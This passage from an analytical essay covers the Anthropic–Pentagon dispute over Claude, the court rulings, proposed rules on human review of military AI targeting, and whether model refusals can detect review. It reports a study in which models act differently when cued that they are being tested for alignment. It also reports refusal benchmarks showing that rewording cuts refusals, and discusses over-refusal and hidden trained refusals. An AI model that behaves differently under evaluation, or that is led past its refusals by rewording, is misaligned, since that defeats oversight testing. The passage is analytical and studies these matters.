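Two episodes lay behind the warning. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a negotiating meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. In the other episode, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president,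 Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

The phone call is the better evidence for Michael's side. A procedure that requires an officer to call a company during an attack is badly designed, whatever one thinks of the red line. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) reports a similar complaint from a senior official, who told Axios that negotiating individual use cases was impractical. But an officer would need to call only if the Pentagon wanted Claude for one of the two uses that Anthropic barred. The Pentagon says it intends neither, according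 to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

The San Francisco court case weakened the argument that Anthropic might interfere remotely with models the Pentagon uses. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can only update it by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Judge Lin described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

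The government then shifted to a different concern, that Anthropic might secretly train its moral judgments into a model before delivery. This is more technically plausible, because a refusal learned in training stays in the model wherever it is deployed. Testing before deployment should expose some of these refusals, though Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release leaves little time for it. Undisclosed refusals would be a problem for any commander and for anyone who wants reviewers to understand how their tools fail. Nothing in the August order indicates that Anthropic had planted any. The Pentagon had worked with the company's restrictions for about two years and had granted it a top-secret facility clearance.

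### From the January memo to the designations

The Pentagon first demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier in a strategy memo, which requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That language bars suppliers from setting limits stricter than the law, but it does not address how anyone reviews a model's output.

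Michael and Amodei were still exchanging drafts by email when Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger.

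Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei, "I think we are very close here", even though the company had just been described as an unacceptable threat.

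The determination rested on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert national security systems, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product. Challenges under the 2018 Act go only to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed both there and in San Francisco on 9 March.

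Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

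### The San Francisco ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin thought both facts were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

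Anthropic won, and the ruling protects a company's right to argue for human oversight, but it does not let a company impose oversight on an unwilling customer. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". It may therefore reject a model because it dislikes the terms, as long as it does not unlawfully punish the supplier for its opinions.

### The D.C. Circuit's opinion and dissent

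A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks the company disapproves of, and that these had more than once stopped tasks government users requested. The dispute over the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

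Anthropic argued that the Act was aimed at hostile actors. The majority answered that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", because it read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. The majority answered the argument that Anthropic has no remote switch by saying that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

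This reading also affects other suppliers. A trained refusal or a classifier is designed to withhold some function from a user, and the more reliably it does so, the more clearly it fits the majority's definition. OpenAI's control over its safety stack seems to fit at least as well as Anthropic's training of Claude. The defence secretary does not have to exclude a supplier that fits the definition, and before doing so he must find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But in this case the majority accepted what it called a "clean break" instead of an inquiry into each possible use. Any supplier that now refuses to loosen a restriction risks the same penalty.

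Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the neighbouring terms in the statute, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. On that view, a supplier that states its restrictions openly and enforces them honestly is not a supply-chain risk. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or face the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, raises the same concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

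The two rulings conflict less on the statutes than the headlines suggested. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but the rulings do conflict on motive. Lin found that the government was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. The refusal and the criticism came in the same week, so the government may well have been reacting to both.

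On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

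Little of this concerned human review. Lin decided a case about retaliation, procedure and the meaning of "adversary". The D.C. Circuit decided what the Pentagon may exclude from its supply chain and what counts as a security risk. Neither judgment depended on how long officers spend on a target or how many nominations they reject. Katsas assigned the decision to the president and the secretary, which is different from finding that the military's oversight works.

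### How much "lawful" requires

Critics of the chain-of-command view object that "lawful" is a weak standard when the customer, the Pentagon, writes some of the rules. If the Pentagon deleted the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09, a contract allowing any lawful use would not restore it.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* claims that the January memo "apparently removed" Directive 3000.09's requirement for human judgment over the use of force. The memo's public text does not support this claim. It mentions neither the directive nor human judgment over the use of force, and it repeals nothing. The memo also has a classified annex, so its full contents are not public. Human Rights Watch also argues that the memo's push for rapid adoption would violate the requirement. Haste may well make the requirement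 harder to meet, but the requirement still applies.

Human Rights Watch misdescribed the memo but had grounds for concern, because the memo creates a way to weaken Directive 3000.09 without announcing a new one. Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements", and listed testing and evaluation among the possible barriers. The directive, which requires testing and senior review, is not a statute, and the memo does not exempt it. Hegseth also ordered that all existing AI policy guidance be brought into line with the memo, in which he tells staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

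The Pentagon generally answers that people remain in charge. The military said humans make the final calls in the Iran campaign, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. During the negotiations, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". These assurances describe present practice, and a human can make the final call without reviewing anything.

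A better reply from defenders of the chain of command is that the Pentagon cannot rewrite the law of armed conflict by memo, so the duty to verify a target would remain even if the directive were revised. Suppliers can change their rules too, and Anthropic had already loosened its own for national security customers. When the Pentagon weakens a rule, the officials responsible answer to an elected president, and members of Congress can question them, as Gallego did about the directive.

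As that reply shows, some legal duty would remain, but it is loose. The law requires "feasible" precautions but does not specify how many minutes an officer must spend on a nomination or whether the officer must open the reports behind a summary. A commander handling dozens of fleeting targets in a shift could sincerely judge that the situation allowed only a quick look. Whether that look would catch a wrong target then depends on staffing, training and pace, which commanders themselves set.

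## The case for rules set by legislatures and treaties

Commanders can change the staffing, training and pace of review without outside approval, and the Pentagon can replace a supplier that objects. Supporters of legislation conclude that neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers should write the rules they have to follow. A contract can end and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, but a statute binds the Pentagon and all its suppliers until Congress changes it.

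The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements. If Congress copied the testing and senior review requirements in Directive 3000.09 into a statute word for word, the board could no longer waive them.

Legislation also avoids the main objection to limits set by suppliers, which is that suppliers are unelected. Voters elect Congress, and the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces. Because a statute applies to every supplier, a company that wants human review would not lose the contract to a rival that doesn't.

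The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in a 2026 paper that Congress also needs to act soon. Weapons programmes gain defenders once they are funded, and doctrine adapts to the tools forces already have. A requirement is therefore easier to impose as a condition of fielding a system than as a change to one in daily use. By that reasoning, Congress is already late in setting requirements for Maven, which is in use now.

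### Human judgment in the defence authorisation act

Congress sets such rules mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill it passes each year to set defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to leave commanders and operators able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The first phrase comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which has never clearly defined it.

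The committee tried to make the phrase more specific through design requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its target selection. The text would also write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not bar AI from nuclear targeting, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

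If these rules cover decision support, the records they require would matter most. An off switch does little for an officer reading Maven's list, because nothing happens until somebody acts on the list. A record of why the missile launcher came first would let the officer check the reasons for the ranking, and an inspector check them later. But the explanation a language model writes may not match what produced its answer, and a record of the software's logic would not show what the officer did. To learn whether anyone reviewed the target, an inspector would also need to know how long the nomination was open, which sources the officer consulted and how often that officer rejected nominations.

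The word "appropriate" would be as open to interpretation in a statute as it is in the directive. The committee also requires systems to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and "Department of Defense policy". The Pentagon can rewrite that policy, which would change what this part of the statute requires.

The text largely follows a bill that Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June, and includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Kelly's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin also had proposals. The committee's Republican majority accepted the Reed and Coons framework into the base text, probably in part because it forbids so little.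 The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

None of this was law in early December. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version and the Senate's had cleared committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). It is unclear whether the House version had an equivalent of the Senate's human-judgment rules. Outside groups were still lobbying. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) warned in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the senators' proposals left important gaps in protecting civilians. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on 22 October, the Center for American Progress called for "robust guardrails" in the act.

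The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a draft dated 8 December, appears to be the version the two chambers negotiated, since it provides for a joint explanatory statement. The section headings in its titles on procurement and on research and testing cover autonomy in unmanned surface vessels and data security for AI systems, but not human judgment over force. Such rules could as easily be in a later title, so the headings do not show whether the draft keeps the Senate's framework.

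### Certification before purchase

Good review depends partly on what data the model learned from and how its makers tested it, which are settled before any officer sees the software. ARI therefore wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A system would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. Its supplier would provide a "model card", a standard document listing the training data and its known gaps, the conditions under which the model has worked in tests, the ways it fails, and the uses to avoid.

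Maven's history shows how such a card could help. According to ARI, Maven's computer-vision system was trained on imagery of the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and the Americans tried to use Maven to track refugee movements, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. A card that described this gap would have warned users in advance. It would also help reviewers learn what kinds of mistakes the software makes.

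The explainability standard is the weakest part. ARI itself describes neural networks as opaque even to their designers. The standard would exclude every current language model if read strictly, and would become a formality if read loosely. Timing is also a problem, because Maven gained its language models years after the project began, and a certificate issued with the original contract would have covered none of them. Congress would have to require a new certificate for major upgrades, which would conflict with Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release.

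Someone independent would also have to check what the supplier writes. The Senate committee assigns realistic testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### What five seconds would guarantee

ARI also proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. An operational commander could waive the minimum if a mission needed it, with notice to Congress, and the law would exclude defensive systems that must act faster. ARI compares this notice with what Congress already receives about cyber operations and covert action. The aim is to reverse the burden of justification, so that a human decision is the default and a commander who wants to do without one has to explain why.

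ARI takes its five-second minimum from research on situational awareness. People need roughly three seconds to form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. But one of the two studies cited for these figures tested how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp the traffic around them, which is a different task from deciding whether a truck carries a missile.

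The paper's military evidence fits the proposal badly. ARI relies on two incidents in the 2003 Iraq war in which American Patriot air-defence batteries fired on friendly aircraft. It concludes that an operator with ten seconds or less could not meaningfully override the system, yet its proposal allows for half that time. ARI's own exclusion would probably also have exempted the Patriot, because it is a defensive system that has to react quickly. ARI concedes that time is "necessary but insufficient" and that operators also need training, a good interface and a command culture in which they are expected to question the machine.

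Still, software can enforce the delay the rule requires, and an inspector can test for it. Neither is possible with a standard such as "appropriate levels of human judgment". If operators handled engagements one at a time, the rule would limit each operator to 720 per hour. It would also produce a count of waivers. It could not make operators look at the screen or give them any evidence beyond what the screen shows.

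The rule's wording would determine whether it guaranteed even that much. ARI says the rule would turn autonomous operation into semi-autonomous operation, in which the system waits for approval. A time window alone does not ensure this. A drone that announces its target, waits five seconds and fires unless somebody stops it would comply with the window but still be an autonomous weapon. The statute would have to prohibit the system from firing unless a person approves. It would also have to specify whether forty drones with forty targets need forty windows or one.

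As proposed, the rule would not apply to the list on the targeting officer's screen, because it covers autonomous engagement and Maven only recommends targets. Congress could extend it to recommendations, but five seconds of review per target would be almost meaningless. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, one officer could meet the requirement for a day's targets in under half an hour. Reviewing all 13,000 targets from the 38 days would take about 18 hours.

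The military could staff a longer minimum review time for many targets. Reviewing 340 targets a day for ten minutes each would take about 57 hours of work, or seven people on eight-hour shifts, and double or triple that if several officers must each review every target. Staff could review targets planned months ahead before the war began. A longer minimum would be harder to apply to dynamic targets, which emerge during the fighting, because a launcher can drive away in ten minutes. More than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic. Congress would need to set a shorter minimum for those, or allow a waiver that commanders might use for almost a third of the campaign's targets. Even then, the officer could spend the ten minutes rereading the same summary. A time rule for decision support would therefore be more effective if the law also required the reviewer to open a second source.

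### Why treaty talks mostly leave decision support out

International negotiators have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, under which states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. Decision support falls outside the talks because a person has to act on its output. Blanchard and Bruun note that the convention's expert group has mostly not treated AI as essential to the subject. The talks can thus arguably cover a landmine but not a language model that ranks targets. Interest in decision support grew later, largely after reports of its use in Gaza and Ukraine.

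Blanchard and Bruun see three options for governments: adding decision support to the existing Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process for it, or taking no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the technologies could justify any of these, and that the choice will depend on political will. They recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed, and that any new effort use the lessons about human oversight from the Geneva talks.

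Adding decision support to the Geneva talks would save time on procedure, but it would also give governments that oppose new rules another issue to dispute. A separate process could start with the quality of review, which is the main difficulty with decision support, but it would have no draft or agreed vocabulary to build on. The third option would keep the existing duty to take "feasible" precautions, which is loosely defined.

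The convention's review conference in November 2026 made the first option look less attractive. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that scores of countries agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to begin in 2026. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker wording. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen less favourably.

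Even success in 2028 would leave Maven untouched if the treaty covered only autonomous weapons.

### Speed, secrecy and rivals

The Geneva talks are in their fourteenth year, while new AI models arrive within months of one another. National legislation can move faster than the talks. The Reed and Coons bill went from introduction to the committee's text in two days, although that text was still not law six months later. A statute also stays applicable for longer if it regulates the review rather than the technology, because minutes, records and the authority to refuse mean the same thing whichever model wrote the summary. It would also avoid the disagreement Tan found over what "autonomous weapons" means, since a duty could apply whenever an officer approves a target, however the term is defined.

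Critics also doubt that anyone could verify such rules in classified systems. Within one country, verification depends mostly on access and political will. Members of the armed services committees and their cleared staff can read classified records if the law requires the military to keep them. Verification between countries is much harder. Arms inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot see how long a foreign officer looked at a screen, and a government is very unlikely to let a rival inspect its targeting software. A treaty on human review would have to rely largely on trust and each army's own discipline, as much of the law of armed conflict already does.

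The Pentagon gives most weight to the objection that an enemy may not slow down. ARI replies that hasty autonomy is itself a weakness, because an opponent can study a system's errors and provoke them, and because some of those errors kill friendly troops. But it accepts that jamming is the strongest argument for autonomy. A weapon that needs approval is useless once the enemy has cut its link to the person who approves. ARI's answer is to use the waiver of the minimum time, so in a war with heavy jamming, waivers might be most common where an error is hardest to stop.

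This objection is much weaker for decision support. Maven's users are still connected to the network when they read its lists, and many of the targets will still be there an hour later. China, Washington's main rival, has also accepted the principle, at least in words. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 20 November 2026). As Bessent described it, the commitment would not prevent a stricter American law, but it is so loose that an officer who signs a list without reading it would comply.

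## Can a model's restrictions tell whether a person has reviewed its output?

A supplier might hope to improve on the proposed laws and treaties by building a model that withholds a target list from an officer who would sign it unread. Something in or around the model would have to distinguish that officer from one who would read the list carefully. Refusals and classifiers act on the text of a request or answer as it passes through the software, but review happens afterwards, at another desk and often in another program.

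In a memo to Anthropic's staff on 27 February 2026, which later leaked, Dario Amodei argued that an AI model does not "know" whether there is a human in the loop, or whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans, The Decoder reports. He was attacking the "safety layer" in OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon, and wrote that in military use such layers were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". The percentages are rhetoric, and Amodei was writing on the day the Pentagon dropped Anthropic and signed with OpenAI, its rival. But his technical argument doesn't depend on the percentages, and it applies equally to restrictions in Anthropic's own models.

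### The same ten sites from three staffs

Suppose a language model receives a paragraph of intelligence on each of ten suspected missile sites, with a request to rank the sites by military importance and justify each ranking in one sentence.

In the first case, a headquarters is running an exercise, and its planners have invented all ten sites. In the second, a staff at war uses the ranking to decide where to look first, and its analysts check the imagery and original reports for each site before anyone nominates it. In the third, a staff copies the ranking into a form, and the commander signs it without reading it. The model receives the same prompt in all three cases, so it gives the same answer, apart from random variation in phrasing. If it refuses, it therefore refuses the exercise and the careful staff as well as the careless one.

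The example is realistic, since Anthropic listed both "modeling and simulation" and "operational planning" among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. The wording of prompts may also vary less than it would if people typed freely. If Maven's users had built an assistant to rank sites, it would probably send much the same template whoever used it.

When staffs that check a model's output and staffs that don't are equally likely to send a request, receiving it does not change the probability of review. Suppose 100 such requests for target lists arrive, 80 from staffs that check every site and 20 from staffs that check none. If the model refuses half of them, with nothing in the text to show which kind of staff sent each one, it will on average block 10 lists that nobody would have checked and 40 that somebody would have. If it refuses nine in ten, the figures become 18 and 72. The ratio stays at one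 to four whatever the refusal rate, because it matches the ratio of careless staffs to careful ones.

Real requests may carry a little more information than this. A careful analyst might ask which report supports the fourth site, or how old the imagery is. A classifier that kept an account's history could detect 300 requests for rankings in one night with no follow-up questions. That would be some evidence of carelessness, but an analyst who does all the checking in Maven's imagery viewer would have the same history. The evidence would also become less reliable over time, because once officers learned that a certain phrase gets them an answer, the careless ones would type it too.

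An officer could tell the model that a person will check each site, and this might well change its answer. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) compared the war judgments of 20 models with and without an explicit cue that the test concerned their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits human intentions. With the cue, all 20 became less willing to start a war, and for nine of them civilian victims replaced the probability of success as the most important factor. The models were a broad selection, not a random sample, and the study did not involve target lists, but it shows that a sentence about a model's situation can shift its judgment. The sentence has the same effect whether or not it is true, so a promise of review from the careless staff would be as effective as one from the careful staff.

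The result also complicates testing. According to the Northern District of California's August order, the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model with prompts that mimic real applications, then compare its responses with those of other models and of people. If a model can infer from a prompt that it is being tested, it may answer more cautiously than it later would for a targeting cell. It is unclear how far this happens with realistic prompts, because the study used an explicit cue. The study recommends experiments with subtler ones.

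Amodei's argument is weaker for fully autonomous weapons than for decision support. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes a possible deployment in which Claude identifies a target, determines that it meets the criteria for an attack, and launches the strike. The model would need a firing command, which would be described in its input, and a supplier could train it to refuse to use that command. It would still be unclear whether a person would review the strike, because a command labelled "engage" might go straight to a launcher or into an officer's queue. A request for a ranked list gives even less indication of whether a person will review the output.

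Some restrictions don't depend on whether a person has reviewed the output. The same opinion notes that Anthropic has disabled Claude for tasks such as making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous however many people check it, so a model can apply that restriction from the text alone. But a ranking of missile sites can be proper staff work in one headquarters and part of a negligent strike in another, and the text alone doesn't show which.

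### Refusals follow subject and wording

Two published tests show what refusals do respond to, and at first sight their results contradict each other.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) built MIL-DEFLECT, a set of 221 questions written without AI assistance by US Army veterans, chief among them one with 20 years in the Special Forces. The questions were meant to be realistic, common in military work, and likely to make current models refuse. The team tested 31 public models and three military ones. A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and a second language model classified the responses that contained one. A hard refusal meant that the tested model declined for reasons of safety or policy, and a deflection meant that it changed the subject or offered only generalities.

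Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest rate of hard refusals, at 98.2%, or about 217 of the 221 questions. The rate varied widely between models, as this selection shows.

| Model | Refused | Deflected | Blank response | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 98.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT 5.2 | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT 5 Mini | 94.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 16.6% |
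| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 66.7% |

(Small remainders are rounding, or cases where the model said it lacked the information.)

The blank responses probably came from classifiers or similar filters outside the model, which FitzGerald and colleagues think a supplier could remove fairly easily for a military customer. The two Grok rows show that letting the model reason before it answered doubled its refusals, although the questions and the people asking them were the same.

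Wording seems to matter a lot. The team also had three language models write variations on the veterans' questions and kept the 1,500 that scored best. All 34 models refused a smaller share of these than of the originals. The refusal rate for Cohere's Command R+ fell from 80.8% to 30.1%. The variations also differed in substance, so wording may not explain the whole drop, but the models that wrote them may well have softened the subject.

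EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for the military, employs everyone who wrote the study, and the paper concludes by arguing for specialised military models that never refuse. High refusal rates in the public models support that argument, though that does not make them obviously wrong. The company also reports that its own EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of the questions, a result it had no commercial reason to invent. Its interest in selling military models shows more in the premise that these queries are all legitimate and that a model "must not refuse" them.

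In the other test, the models almost never refused. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on three American sources: the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. Most models refused none of the questions. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, at nine questions, or 1.7%. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research funded part of the work.

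Two models tested on both MIL-DEFLECT and ARMOR refused far more questions in the first. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% of the MIL-DEFLECT questions and 1.3% of the ARMOR questions. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the MIL-DEFLECT questions and none of the ARMOR questions, of which it answered 94.3% correctly.

Most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues wanted questions that would trigger refusals. Johns and colleagues checked theirs by hand to avoid violence, so that a refusal would reflect a failure to grasp doctrine rather than a filter reacting to a keyword. Some violence remained, including in a multiple-choice question about what constrains an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. To answer it, the model only has to recognise that the harm must not be excessive relative to the military advantage. A model trained to withhold dangerous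 help would probably not refuse this question, because the answer is a rule from a published manual.

Even in this mild set, Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B declined some questions on when a unit may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Qwen declined some questions on the law of neutrality, and Johns and colleagues attribute this to political sensitivity. They add that rare refusals can still matter, because these tend to involve high-consequence subjects such as the treatment of detainees.

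So the two sets of figures are compatible. Neither measures the share of ordinary military requests that a model refuses, since one team selected for refusals and the other tried to avoid them. Both cover publicly available models from 2025 or earlier, whereas the Pentagon has used versions adapted for national security work. Nobody appears to have published comparable refusal rates for the models of late 2026. *MA-Bench* (2026), which appeared in October, instead grades models' military plans against criteria drawn from the Pentagon's joint planning doctrine, and gives particular weight to critical omissions and harmful advice.

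The more important limitation for human review is that neither refusal test included an officer who received the model's answers, checked them or acted on them. A law student and a commander about to approve a strike could both ask the question about 15 civilians, and a model that answers correctly would give them the same answer. To test whether refusals depend on review, researchers would need to give the model matched requests that differ only in their evidence of checking, such as a log of which reports the officer had opened, and measure whether its refusals changed with that evidence.

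This also applies to the disputed contract language about "minimal refusal rates" that The Intercept obtained. If the Pentagon did get a model that seldom refuses, it might lose protection against some dangerous requests, but human review would decrease very little because the refusals had never depended on whether anyone was reviewing the output.

### What the supplier can see

A supplier may have more information than its model. The supplier could compare thousands of requests, question the customer, or send someone to look. How much it can learn depends mostly on where the model runs.

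Anthropic says it can see nothing on the Pentagon's classified networks. In the spring, the D.C. Circuit asked whether and how the company could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic answered in an April filing, reported by Newsday, that it cannot alter a deployed model, which matched its evidence in San Francisco. According to Axios' *Anthropic*, the company also said it had no visibility into the model and no "kill switch" for it.

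These facts help Anthropic answer the charge of sabotage, but they undermine any claim that it could enforce human review. Because the company cannot read the requests, it cannot count them either, and would not know if military staff had approved forty targets in a minute. Its two limits on use depended on the Pentagon's promise to follow them, or on somebody telling the company about a breach.

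The network holds some evidence in the risk scores that Claude Gov records. Whoever runs the network can presumably read them, though Anthropic can't. But a score describes only the prompt, so all three staffs would get the same score for the ten missile sites.

OpenAI claims to have a much better view. Its models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. It does not explain how much of the classified traffic its classifiers or security-cleared staff can examine. If they can examine all of it, they could spot some forms of automation. An account that sends an identical template every four seconds through the night is probably run by a script, and a request to convert coordinates into steering commands for a drone would be suspicious because of its content. OpenAI could block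 either, which Anthropic could not have done on the classified networks.

Neither signal would distinguish the careful staff from the careless one in the example. Both staffs send one request and receive one list, and they differ only in what they do after the list has left OpenAI's servers. To tell them apart, the company would need records from the Pentagon's own software, or an employee present when the list arrives. OpenAI promises cleared engineers who will help the government, but it does not say that any of them will sit with a targeting cell.

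The contract's clause on high-stakes decisions concerns only human approval. Even if OpenAI could verify compliance perfectly, it would know that a person had approved each target, but not whether that person had read anything.

The claim that a model's restrictions can verify human review is therefore strongest for misuse that shows in the text and weakest for the failure most likely in decision support. A supplier with a live connection can do more than one without, but most of what it can add also concerns subject matter.

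### What an approval gate can record

The targeting software is much better placed than the model to tell whether a person has reviewed a nomination. It can include an approval gate, which holds each nomination until an authorised person signs it. In outline, the software would keep a nomination's status as "nominated" until someone logged in with an authorised account, perhaps using a card and a PIN, and signed. It would then change the status to "approved" and record the account and the time. A well-designed gate would also store a digital fingerprint of the exact version on the screen, so that any later change to the justification could be detected.

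This gives an inspector firm evidence that someone signed with an authorised person's credentials, and when, though an intruder might have stolen those credentials. Unlike a refusal, the gate withholds the nomination only until a human acts, then releases it. It works whichever company's model wrote the list, and it would even work for the yellow box around the launcher.

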